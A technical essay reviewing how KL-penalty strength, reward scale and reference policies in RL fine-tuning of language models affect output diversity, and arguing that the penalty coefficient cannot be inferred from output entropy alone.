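Two developers could use the same β and aim at policies with very different diversity, because other terms in the objective also change the exponent on the reference policy. An entropy bonus with weight η, a common addition to RL objectives, changes the exponent to β/(β + η), which is less than 1 and flattens the reference policy. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) subtracts γ times the log reference probability from the reward of correct answers only, which makes the exponent for those answers 1 − γ/β. The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues amounts to setting γ equal to β, which makes the exponent zero and removes the reference policy's preferences among good answers.

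### Collapse built into the objective

Without a KL term, more than one policy is optimal when several correct answers earn the same reward. Dymetman points out that always giving the same correct answer earns as much reward as giving every correct answer in its original proportion. The training process then determines which policy emerges.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyzed a policy that chooses among several answers that earn 1 and a single answer that earns 0. They proved that if the training steps are small enough, a policy trained with GRPO or REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, will with probability 1 end up giving only one of the correct answers. Which answer that is depends on chance. Whenever the policy samples a correct answer, the update makes that answer more probable, so it is more likely to be sampled and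 reinforced again.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse does not even need chance. They follow the exact gradient of the expected reward for a policy that directly chooses an outcome. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

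$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each outcome's update scales with its advantage multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one therefore gets the larger update, which widens its lead and makes its next update larger. The paper concludes that collapse is unavoidable, whatever the exploration method.

The two-answer example supports a narrower conclusion, because the effect on entropy depends on which answers are rewarded. If both answers earn 1, both advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, so training has an effect only when one answer earns less than the other. If only the rare answer earns 1, its probability climbs from 0.1 toward 1, and entropy rises until that probability reaches 0.5, then falls. A run that stops partway can therefore produce more varied output than the model it started from,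 even with no penalty.

Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective. It effectively replaces each reward $r_i$ with $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$, so an outcome's adjusted reward falls as its probability rises relative to the reference. At the optimal policy, all these adjusted rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the feedback stops. Sinha and colleagues themselves later describe the penalty as opposing collapse and needing careful tuning.

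Their experiments show that a regularizer can fail to prevent collapse. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO settled in one region despite an entropy bonus. Dividing each outcome's reward by its estimated frequency removed the feedback, and the policy then covered all four regions.

Dymetman offers a different explanation, that a small but positive β itself causes the loss of diversity. For rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy approaches what he calls the filtered model as β goes to zero. This is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. It loses no variety among correct answers, but a neural network may be unable to represent it. The network would have to coordinate its choices at every token to produce only correct responses, and all of them in their original proportions. Memorizing one correct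 response is far easier. When β is small, any gain in the share of correct answers outweighs the KL penalty, so training favors a policy that memorizes one response over a more varied policy that makes more mistakes.

He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The trained policy's choice of each token can depend only on the previous token, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first. The base model's entropy is about 3.1 nats and the filtered model's is about 2.0. The trained policy's entropy is 2.52 at β = 0.5 and 1.10 at β = 0.2, where 97 percent of the probability is on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1 it is 0.22, with 97 percent on one sequence. Other policies with the same restriction could have come much closer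 to the filtered model, but the objective did not favor them.

In this example, lower entropy does mean a smaller β, as inferring penalty strength from entropy requires. The example is a toy case with a known reward and reference policy, and Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. When training began from the base model with a very small β, the policy collapsed even though it could represent the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The final entropy can therefore depend on the order of training as well as on the last β.

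Diversity also collapses because the developer never samples most of the correct answers. Gai and colleagues model a developer who samples responses from the base model and gives a reward of 1 only to the correct ones found. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. In 32 samples, the first has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once and the second only 28 percent. If only the first appears, the second is treated as wrong, and the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by $e^{1/\beta}$. When β is small, the policy almost never produces the second answer, even though it is correct. Drawing more samples per prompt would reduce the problem without changing the penalty.

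### Whether RL can raise diversity

Some of the same papers claim that RL with a KL penalty cannot increase diversity. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the correct answers keep their initial proportions, a result they title "Diversity Never Improves with KL regularization". Gai and colleagues show that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had, which they call a reinforcement bias. If the developer has found every correct answer, however, proportional gains leave the ratios between them unchanged, so the distribution over correct answers becomes no sharper even though the more common answers gain more probability.

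These results depend on equal rewards for all correct answers, and they apply only to diversity among those answers. In the two-answer example with the rare answer correct, entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. This does not contradict the theorem, because with only one correct answer there is no diversity among correct answers to change. But someone who samples the model also sees wrong answers, and would find its output more varied than before.

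Training with a weak penalty can raise total entropy when several correct answers earn equal rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and ten correct answers 0.01 each, so its entropy is 0.56 nats. With a very small β, the optimal policy moves almost all the probability to the ten correct answers, which remain equally likely, and entropy rises to about 2.30 nats. If the reference policy instead gives a single correct answer 0.5 and ten wrong ones 0.05 each, the same training lowers entropy from 1.84 nats to almost zero, and the model loses variety only in its wrong answers.

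## Why output entropy cannot determine the penalty

Given a reference policy and a reward, anyone can calculate the entropy of the optimal policy at any β. But an outsider cannot infer β from an assistant's outputs without more information, even with unlimited samples and exact token probabilities. In statistical terms, β is non-identifiable, meaning that different values of it can produce exactly the same observations.

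### The proof

Suppose a developer multiplies both β and every reward by 10. The objective becomes ten times as large for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the same policy is still best, even if the network can represent only some policies. With plain gradient ascent, a developer who also divides the learning rate by 10 gets the same policy at every step of training. The outputs therefore depend on the ratio of reward to β and can't be used to determine either one separately.

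The reference policy leaves even more freedom. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

DPO rests on this equation, which holds for any policy. For any β and any reference policy that covers the same responses, an assistant with response probabilities π is optimal under the reward $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives back π. The reward can leave out the equation's last term, $\beta \ln Z(x)$, because it is the same for every response to a prompt and so doesn't affect the optimum. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a matching result with no reference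 policy, which is equivalent to using a uniform one.

The reference policy must cover the same responses, but this rules out very little because language models give nearly every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability.

An outsider can't determine β by adding prompts either, even though the same β applies to all of them. A prompt with $k$ possible responses supplies $k-1$ independent probabilities, but it also adds $k-1$ unknown reward gaps, and the reference policy is unknown too.

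So far we have assumed that the outsider knows the whole distribution. Entropy reduces that distribution to one number, which different distributions can share. Two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325 nats, and so do three answers with probabilities of 0.923, 0.0385 and 0.0385. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, point out that two policies can have equal entropy even if one spreads its probability over good responses only and the other includes bad ones. Those two policies would receive very different rewards.

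### Six histories of the same output

Suppose an assistant answers a question A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. Each training history in the table produces exactly these probabilities. In every history that includes a reward, A earns more than B.

| What the developer did | β | KL distance from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized RL from an even reference (0.5, 0.5), with a reward gap of 1 | 0.455 | 0.37 |
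| The same, with a reward gap of 10 | 4.55 | 0.37 |
| Penalized RL from a (0.75, 0.25) reference, with a reward gap of 1 | 0.910 | 0.07 |
| SFT alone, on data in which 90 percent of the answers are A | none | no reference policy |
| Penalized RL from an even reference, with a reward gap of 1, then sampling at a temperature of 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.13 |
| RL with no penalty from an even reference, with a reward gap of 1, stopped early | 0 | 0.37 |

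The odds in favor of A are 9 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 9, or 2.197. Under penalized RL, the log-odds at the optimum equal those of the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. An even reference has log-odds of zero, so the reward gap must be 2.197 times β. A (0.75, 0.25) reference has log-odds of ln 3, which is half of ln 9, so the same reward gap produces the same 9 to 1 odds with twice the β.

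SFT involves no reward, but *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows how to rewrite the result of SFT as the result of penalized RL. The effective reward is the penalty coefficient β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability in the example data and its probability under the base model. This works for any β, so the same SFT model can be described as the product of penalized RL with any coefficient. Li and Liu caution that real SFT doesn't compute such a reward, and that the rewriting fails when the examples contain responses the base model would practically never give.

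In the temperature example, training ends at (0.75, 0.25). Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 then squares the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. An outsider who could read the probabilities before the operator applied the temperature would rule this history out. (With longer responses the software applies the temperature to each token in turn, so the effect on whole responses is less simple.)

The run with no penalty approaches 100 percent A. If it follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches 90 percent after about 66 updates and 99 percent after about 540. Under the natural policy gradient, an idealized algorithm, stopping early is exactly equivalent to using a penalty. The algorithm changes the log-probability of each response at a rate equal to its advantage, so after training for a time $t$ with no penalty the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{tr}$. That is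 the optimal policy for β = 1/t, for any number of responses. Stopping at $t$ = 2.197 gives the same model as training to the optimum at β = 0.455.

The six histories have either a β between 0 and 4.55 or no β at all. The run with the largest β moved exactly as far from its reference as the run with no penalty.

### Training without a fixed β

With an adaptive controller, the developer chooses a target KL distance in place of β. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used one for some experiments because models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances. Their controller followed this rule:

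$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 12, β rises by 2 percent, the most that the clip function allows in one update. Thirty-five such updates in a row would double it. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for a model that wrote vivid descriptions and at 10 nats for one that wrote cheerful text. Each run used 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, which was enough for β to end far from its starting value.

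The final β depends on the scale of the reward. In the two-answer example, a KL target of 0.37 nats from an even reference gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) whatever the reward gap, but the final β is 0.455 if the gap is 1 and 4.55 if it is 10.

The same experiments show that a reference policy can be narrower than any public model. Before RL, Ziegler and colleagues sharpened GPT-2's distribution with a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the task, and used the sharpened model as both the starting point and the reference. An outsider who compared the finished policy with ordinary GPT-2 would have attributed the sharpening to RL.

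A developer could instead fix a minimum average reward and look for the policy that achieves it while staying closest to the reference. Pan and colleagues show that this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$, where λ is the multiplier that enforces the minimum. A KL penalty produces the same policies, with 1/β in place of λ. If A earns 1, B earns 0 and the minimum is 0.9, the result is (0.9, 0.1) from any reference policy that gives A less than 0.9. The method that Pan and colleagues propose maximizes entropy subject to the same minimum, and with only two answers it also gives (0.9, 0.1). A developer who preserves as much variety as the minimum allows could therefore release a model with the same entropy as one trained with a weak penalty.

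Best-of-n sampling has no coefficient either, and a developer can build its effect into a model by fine-tuning on the winning responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 2 as an example and lists several later methods for distilling best-of-n into a new model. The procedure uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their scale. It returns B only if all n samples are B, so B's new probability is its old one raised to the power n. The same output distribution of (0.9, 0.1) can therefore come from taking the better of two samples from a reference of about (0.68, 0.32), or the best of 16 from a reference of about (0.13, 0.87), which strongly favors B.

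Gao and colleagues, like many other researchers, treated $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the KL distance of best-of-n from ordinary sampling. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. At n = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats, while the actual distance in the example just given is 1.50. With two equally likely answers, the distance cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely include the same one twice, as with long texts. A student that imitated best-of-16 perfectly would therefore stay within 1.84 nats of its reference even with no penalty.

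### What more access would identify

Someone with access to both the assistant and its reference policy can compare the probabilities they give to the same response. If training reached its optimum, the log of the ratio equals r/β, up to a constant for each prompt. If the probabilities of two responses went from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), for example, the reward gap between them is 2.197β, so β could be 0.455 with a gap of 1 or 4.55 with a gap of 10. The comparison does yield the KL distance, which is more useful than β for some purposes, whether or not training reached its optimum.

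The two models together can even reproduce the effect of other penalties. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved that the optimal policies for every β are geometric mixtures of the reference policy and a single trained one:

$$\pi_{\beta/w}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-w}\;\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)^{w}.$$

When the reference is even, a weight $w$ of 0.5 turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.75, 0.25), as doubling β would have. An outsider can therefore generate text as if the penalty had been twice or half as strong, without knowing its actual strength. When the reference is even, $w$ = 2 has the same effect as a sampling temperature of 0.5.

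Liu and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained at β = 0.1 to summarize Reddit posts. They compared mixtures equivalent to β values from 0.2 down to 0.01 with models retrained at those values, using Google's PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates generally agreed, even for weights above 1, which extrapolate beyond the trained model. This suggests that real training at least roughly follows the theoretical family of policies. However, agreement in win rates is only weak evidence of agreement in entropy, and the mixing happens one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole responses. Operators can also use the method to change the effective β after training, so an assistant's outputs could correspond to a penalty that no training run used.

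Even if we knew the exact KL distance, we might not be able to tell how much reward the policy gained in training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high values are not very rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL distance close to zero. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of a million once in a trillion responses. A policy that earns it once in 100,000 responses, but is otherwise the same, has an average reward about 10 higher and a KL distance of about 0.00015 nats. The two open reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, so such cases may be uncommon in practice.

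If the reward scale and the reference policy are also known, β can be calculated by dividing the reward gap by the change in log-odds. This calculation assumes that training reached its optimum, which it often does not. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a known reward function and found a significant gap from the optimum after 2 million samples, although longer training closed most of it. In RLVR, the resulting error in β can be enormous. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a run with β at 0.001 raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 90 percent, the calculation returns a β of 0.455, which is 455 times too large. The optimal policy at the true β would almost never be wrong, and the run stopped far short of it.

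Responses with intermediate rewards allow a partial check, because at the optimum of the penalized objective, the log-probability ratio is linear in reward with a slope of 1/β. But natural policy gradient without a penalty also produces a linear relationship throughout training, so a good linear fit does not prove that the slope reflects a penalty.

With checkpoints and training logs, we don't have to assume that the policy reached an optimum. Logs can record β, including how it changed over training if a controller adjusted it, and checkpoints show whether the policy was still changing when training ended. Lambert shows the public logs of an RL run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs, while the KL distance from the reference rises and then fluctuates. Someone with only the last few checkpoints could easily mistake that levelling-off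 for the effect of a penalty.

### The parallel with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behavior, but more than one reward can explain the same behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward is left undetermined when the agent maximizes reward plus entropy, with a known weight on entropy. If there are $n$ situations and $k$ possible actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the agent's policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ remain free. Observing two agents that have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments, or discount future reward differently, determines the reward up to a constant.

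That result relies on knowing the entropy weight, which corresponds to β. Observers of chat assistants are trying to find that weight and don't know the reward either, so their equation has one more unknown. A second model helps only a little. Suppose a developer trains two assistants to their optima with the same reward but different penalties, starting from the same reference model, which favors neither of two answers. If the assistants choose answer A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, their log-odds are 2.197 and 1.099. The second β is therefore twice the first, but observers still can't determine either value.

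*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the identifiability conditions to other regularizers and notes an exception. If an agent always takes the best action, its behavior shows which action is best but not by how much. A collapsed assistant comes close to this. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and A's reward is higher by 1, B has a probability of 0.000045 at β = 0.1 and about 2 in a billion at β = 0.05. A thousand samples from either model would very probably all be A. Once a model has collapsed this far, its samples give almost no information about how much weaker the penalty might have been.

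Several groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF models anyway, to find out what the training rewarded. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) lists non-identifiability as a weakness of its method, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce it by giving special attention to the preference pairs that a reconstructed reward gets wrong.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used only samples from a finished model and its SFT starting point to estimate a reward. They trained a network to pick out the finished model's response from a set that also contained four responses from the SFT model, and treated the network's score as the reward. Across five known reward models, the score's rank correlation with the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. Their derivation begins with the reward divided by the penalty β and then drops β, which in effect sets it to 1. Multiplying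 a reward by a positive constant doesn't change these correlations, so high correlations are compatible with any penalty.

Beigi and colleagues also trained a new policy on the recovered reward, using the original run's PPO settings, which an outsider would not have. In one comparison judged by GPT-4, the new policy's responses beat the original's 48 percent of the time. The KL divergence between the new policy and the original was still 0.024, compared with 0.046 between the SFT model and the original. The method recovered what the training favored much better than how far the training moved the model.

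### Whether prior knowledge can fill the gap

A fair objection is that the proof relies on training histories nobody would produce, since developers do not choose reward scales and recipes at random. A reward gap of 10 with a β of 4.55 may be mathematically equivalent to a gap of 1 with a β of 0.455, but an observer who knows common practice need not consider them equally likely.

Reward scales follow some conventions. Most RLVR rewards are 0 or 1. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 1 means about 73 percent of raters prefer it. An outsider could in principle collect ratings and estimate the gap, but developers may rescale the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across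 the reference policy's outputs.

A convention like that can make it possible to estimate β. If the reward for each prompt had a normal distribution with a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the optimal policy's KL distance would be $1/(2\beta^2)$, and a distance of 10 nats would imply a β of about 0.22. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they give only an upper bound on β, because at the optimum they can change the log-odds of a response by at most 1/β. For example, if a response's probability rose from one in a million to 90 percent, its log-odds rose by about 16, so β was at most about 0.06. The bound fails if training overshoots the optimum, as happened when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the outputs 1 and 2 equally and most runs settled on one of them.

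Both estimates need the reference policy. With the outputs alone, even moderate uncertainty about the reward gap and the reference leaves β poorly determined. Suppose an observer is certain that penalized RL reached its optimum and that nobody altered the sampling temperature, but believes only that the reward gap was between 0.5 and 2 and that the reference gave A a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. An output distribution of (0.9, 0.1) is then compatible with any β from 0.23 to 2.5, a range of more than tenfold.

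Knowledge of training recipes is more informative, but it can make the entropy nearly redundant. Lambert reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from recipes for training models to use tools over many turns. GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and his colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. These recipes restrain training in other ways, mainly by limiting how far the model drifts from the copy that generates its samples.

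An observer who knows this might think, before sampling any responses, that there is a 90 percent chance a new agentic model was trained without a KL penalty. If low entropy is twice as likely without a penalty as with one, observing it raises that probability to about 95 percent. An observer who started at 50 percent would move to about 67 percent. If several developers all set β to zero, differences in entropy between their assistants cannot come from β.

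The factor of two is an assumption. Measuring it requires training runs that vary β while holding the reward, the reference policy and the length of training fixed.

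## Experiments that vary the KL penalty in RLHF

Several studies have trained one model at different values of β and measured how varied its outputs were, but they disagree on whether a stronger penalty raises or lowers diversity.

### A stronger penalty and less diversity

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Meta's LLaMA 7B, now an old and small model, to summarize Reddit posts, with the SFT model as the reference policy. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and scored them on EAD, SBERT and a third measure that counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another. They set β to 0.05 in their main experiments because early trials suggested that this value balanced performance against over-optimization.

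RLHF lowered EAD and SBERT sharply and left the third measure about the same. The LLaMA results appear only as charts, but the team repeated the experiment on five sizes of OPT, another family of Meta models, and published the numbers. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, SBERT fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after RLHF, and EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07. An SBERT of 0.06 means that the 16 summaries of a post all said nearly the same thing.

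This gap is already a problem for the inference, because 0.05 is an ordinary value of β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range for RLHF and DPO as 0.01 to 0.1. An observer who concluded from those 16 summaries that the developers had used an unusually weak penalty would have been wrong.

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 to see whether a stronger penalty would preserve more variety. Models trained with stronger penalties produced less varied summaries of the same post, and their summaries were generally worse. Based on this study alone, low diversity would be a sign of a strong penalty.

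The optimal policy is unlikely to behave this way at β = 1.0. If rewards are roughly normally distributed with a variance of about 1, the optimal policy at that β is only half a nat from the SFT model, measured over a whole summary, so it should be nearly as varied. Collapse would also incur a large KL penalty. If the SFT model gives its most likely summary a probability of one in a million, a policy that always produces that summary has a KL distance of 13.8 nats, and the penalty in reward is 0.14 at β = 0.01 and 13.8 at β = 1.0. Unless the rewards were on a much larger scale than assumed here, the strongly penalized runs probably ended far from their optimum.

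The charts for the sweep show win rates and diversity but not KL distances, so they don't show whether the run at β = 1.0 stayed close to the SFT model, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

### Results in the expected direction

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, found what the inference predicts, though with a different kind of training. Their method samples a batch of completions to a prompt (16, for example), picks the best one with a reward model, and fine-tunes the language model on it, with a KL term to keep the model near its original distribution. They compared two runs from LLaMA 7B that differed only in the coefficient on this term. With a coefficient of zero, the model reached a higher reward, but its completions became very similar. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the completions were almost as varied as the base model's.

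Some models showed easily recognizable signs of collapse, such as apologizing with every refusal, claiming to work on the technical support team of a large company, or ending each answer with an irrelevant platitude.

With only this study as a guide, an observer who saw such habits might reasonably suspect that the coefficient was zero or close to it. But the coefficient does a different job here than in RLHF. If $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected completions, $p_0$ the original model and $p$ the model in training, the loss is

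$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p).$$

A model that could represent any distribution would minimize this loss with a weighted average of the other two:

$$p = \frac{\tilde p + \beta\,p_0}{1+\beta}.$$

At β = 0.35, the original model has 26 percent of the weight in the average that SuperHF trains toward, however large the rewards are. This average is only the target of each step, because SuperHF takes one small training step per batch and applies the loss token by token. In standard RLHF, a large enough gap in reward can drive a response's probability almost to zero at any β. The result is therefore good evidence that a penalty of this form prevents collapse, but weaker evidence about the penalty used in standard RLHF.

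In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using standard PPO with the usual KL penalty and β set to 0.05 or 0.075. The stronger penalty gave more varied outputs and a lower reward, both for ordinary RLHF and for their own method, which adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar text. On its own, this study would make low diversity modest evidence of a weaker penalty, but two values of β can't show whether the trend continues.

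Sun and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues as evidence that the KL penalty strongly influences the trade-off between diversity and quality. In Kirk and colleagues' sweep, however, a stronger penalty reduced both instead of trading one for the other.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) also tried several values of β, in models that write test prompts to provoke harmful replies. It cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues that raised diversity by adjusting β, but it found no value that made the prompts both varied and effective.

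### Why the results might disagree

The three main studies differ in much more than their findings:

| | Kirk and colleagues | Mukobi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | Gemma-2B |
| Training | PPO | Fine-tuning on the best samples | PPO |
| Coefficients compared | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1.0 | 0 and 0.35, then a sweep from 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.075 |
| Outputs compared | 16 responses to one prompt | Pairs of responses from one dataset | 10 responses to one prompt |
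| Diversity under a larger coefficient | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Mukobi and colleagues compared outputs differently from Kirk and colleagues. They paired completions from the same test dataset, without requiring both to answer the same prompt, and measured their similarity with METEOR, a score normally used to compare a machine translation with a human one. A model that gave one fixed answer to each question could still look varied on this test, because the questions differ. The test detects a model that attaches the same apology to everything, while Kirk and colleagues' main test detects a model that has only one summary for each post.

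Kirk and colleagues also measured diversity across prompts, using one summary for each post, and found a much smaller gap between SFT and RLHF. On EAD and SBERT, best-of-16 sampling with the same kind of reward model was about as diverse as SFT or more diverse, so the reward model alone could not explain the loss of diversity under RLHF. But their appendix reports that stronger penalties in the sweep also reduced diversity on this kind of measure, so the choice of measure doesn't fully reconcile the two studies.

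Kirk and colleagues and Sun and colleagues could have reached different results because they tested different ranges of β. The earlier sweep has no run between 0.05 and 0.5, so diversity might rise just above 0.05 and then fall at higher values. The β values in the two studies also might not be comparable. Reward and β affect the optimum only through their ratio, so a β of 0.05 may be a stronger penalty with one reward model than with another.

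The direction of the effect can also depend on the task and the measure. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models that followed general instructions, and suspected that their measures worked poorly on long responses. Sun and colleagues did see differences on such a task, but not always in the same direction. RLHF made Gemma-7B's responses more varied in wording (the share of distinct word sequences rose from 0.215 to 0.235) but less varied in meaning (average similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.73). In summarization, RLHF at the same β cut the same model's share of distinct sequences by two-thirds. Chat assistants mostly write long responses to general instructions, so the summarization results may be a poor guide to them.

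Poor optimization seems the most likely explanation for Kirk and colleagues' result, though none of these studies tested this. PPO was hard to run well on models like LLaMA 7B. Mukobi and colleagues, who spent months tuning it as a baseline, report that 37 percent of the RLHF runs in their hyperparameter sweeps diverged and only 15 percent increased the reward. Kirk and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ based on validation reward. They do not list a separate learning rate for each β in their description of the β sweep. If they reused the same one, it may have suited β = 0.05 but been too high for β = 1.0.

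Their PPO settings suggest a possible mechanism, though this is also conjecture. They normalized advantages, which rescales the scores in each batch to a standard size before the model learns from them. Near the SFT model, a strongly penalized policy can gain little from any change, so its updates should be small. Normalization enlarges them, and much of what it enlarges may be noise from the sampled estimate of the KL divergence. The policy could then drift away from the SFT model and lose both quality and variety.

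The team also froze the first 80 percent of the model's layers, which limits the policies it can represent. A limit of this kind led to collapse in Dymetman's three-token example, but a smaller β made that collapse worse, so freezing doesn't obviously explain the reversal. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the error bars on per-prompt diversity show variation between posts, not between repeated runs. However, the team reports little variation between random seeds when it trained OPT models with RLHF.

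Retuning the learning rate for each β, repeating each run and reporting the KL distance would separate most of these explanations.

### Different diversity at the same coefficient

Even if a stronger penalty always raised diversity in a given model, an outsider would still need to compare different models. The main results from Sun and colleagues show how hard that is. They trained four models to summarize Reddit posts and measured the share of distinct word sequences among ten summaries of each post:

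| Model | β | After SFT | After RLHF | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.213 | 53% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.05 | 0.358 | 0.118 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05 | 0.367 | 0.172 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.228 | 64% |

The model with the strongest penalty kept the most diversity, as expected if stronger regularization preserves it. But the three models with the same β kept between 33 and 53 percent of their diversity, a wider spread than the gap between Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Judging by diversity alone, an observer would have guessed that Gemma-7B had a weaker penalty than Gemma-2B, but their penalties were the same. The two models differed in size and learning rate, and the team trained only a small set of added weights for Gemma-7B during RL. Assistants from different developers differ in at least as many ways.

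The exploration bonus increased diversity while β stayed the same. It rewards the model for choosing a less obvious token when a small auxiliary network fails to predict the model's next internal state. With β at 0.05, the bonus raised Gemma-2B's share of distinct sequences from 0.213 to 0.284 and its reward-model score slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95.

Slocum and colleagues had a more systematic way to vary diversity while holding β fixed. The KL penalty equals β times the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference, which is high when the policy produces text that the reference finds unlikely, minus β times the policy's own entropy. One coefficient therefore controls both closeness to the reference and variety. They gave entropy its own weight, α, so that the objective became

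$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Setting α equal to β gives the standard objective. Raising α alone flattens the optimal policy in the same way as sampling whole responses at a temperature of α/β.

Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preference pairs, keeping β, the weight on the reference term, at 0.1 and raising α, the weight on the entropy term, from 0.1 to as much as 1.1. Two of their main diversity measures, one based on embeddings and the other on a judge model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed, rose steadily. A third, which rated variety of content, rose and then fell at the highest settings, and quality eventually declined. The experiment used a DPO-style loss, so it is weak evidence of how PPO would behave. It shows that diversity can vary widely at the same β once a developer adds an entropy term, though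 the researchers note that entropy bonuses in RL are usually orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

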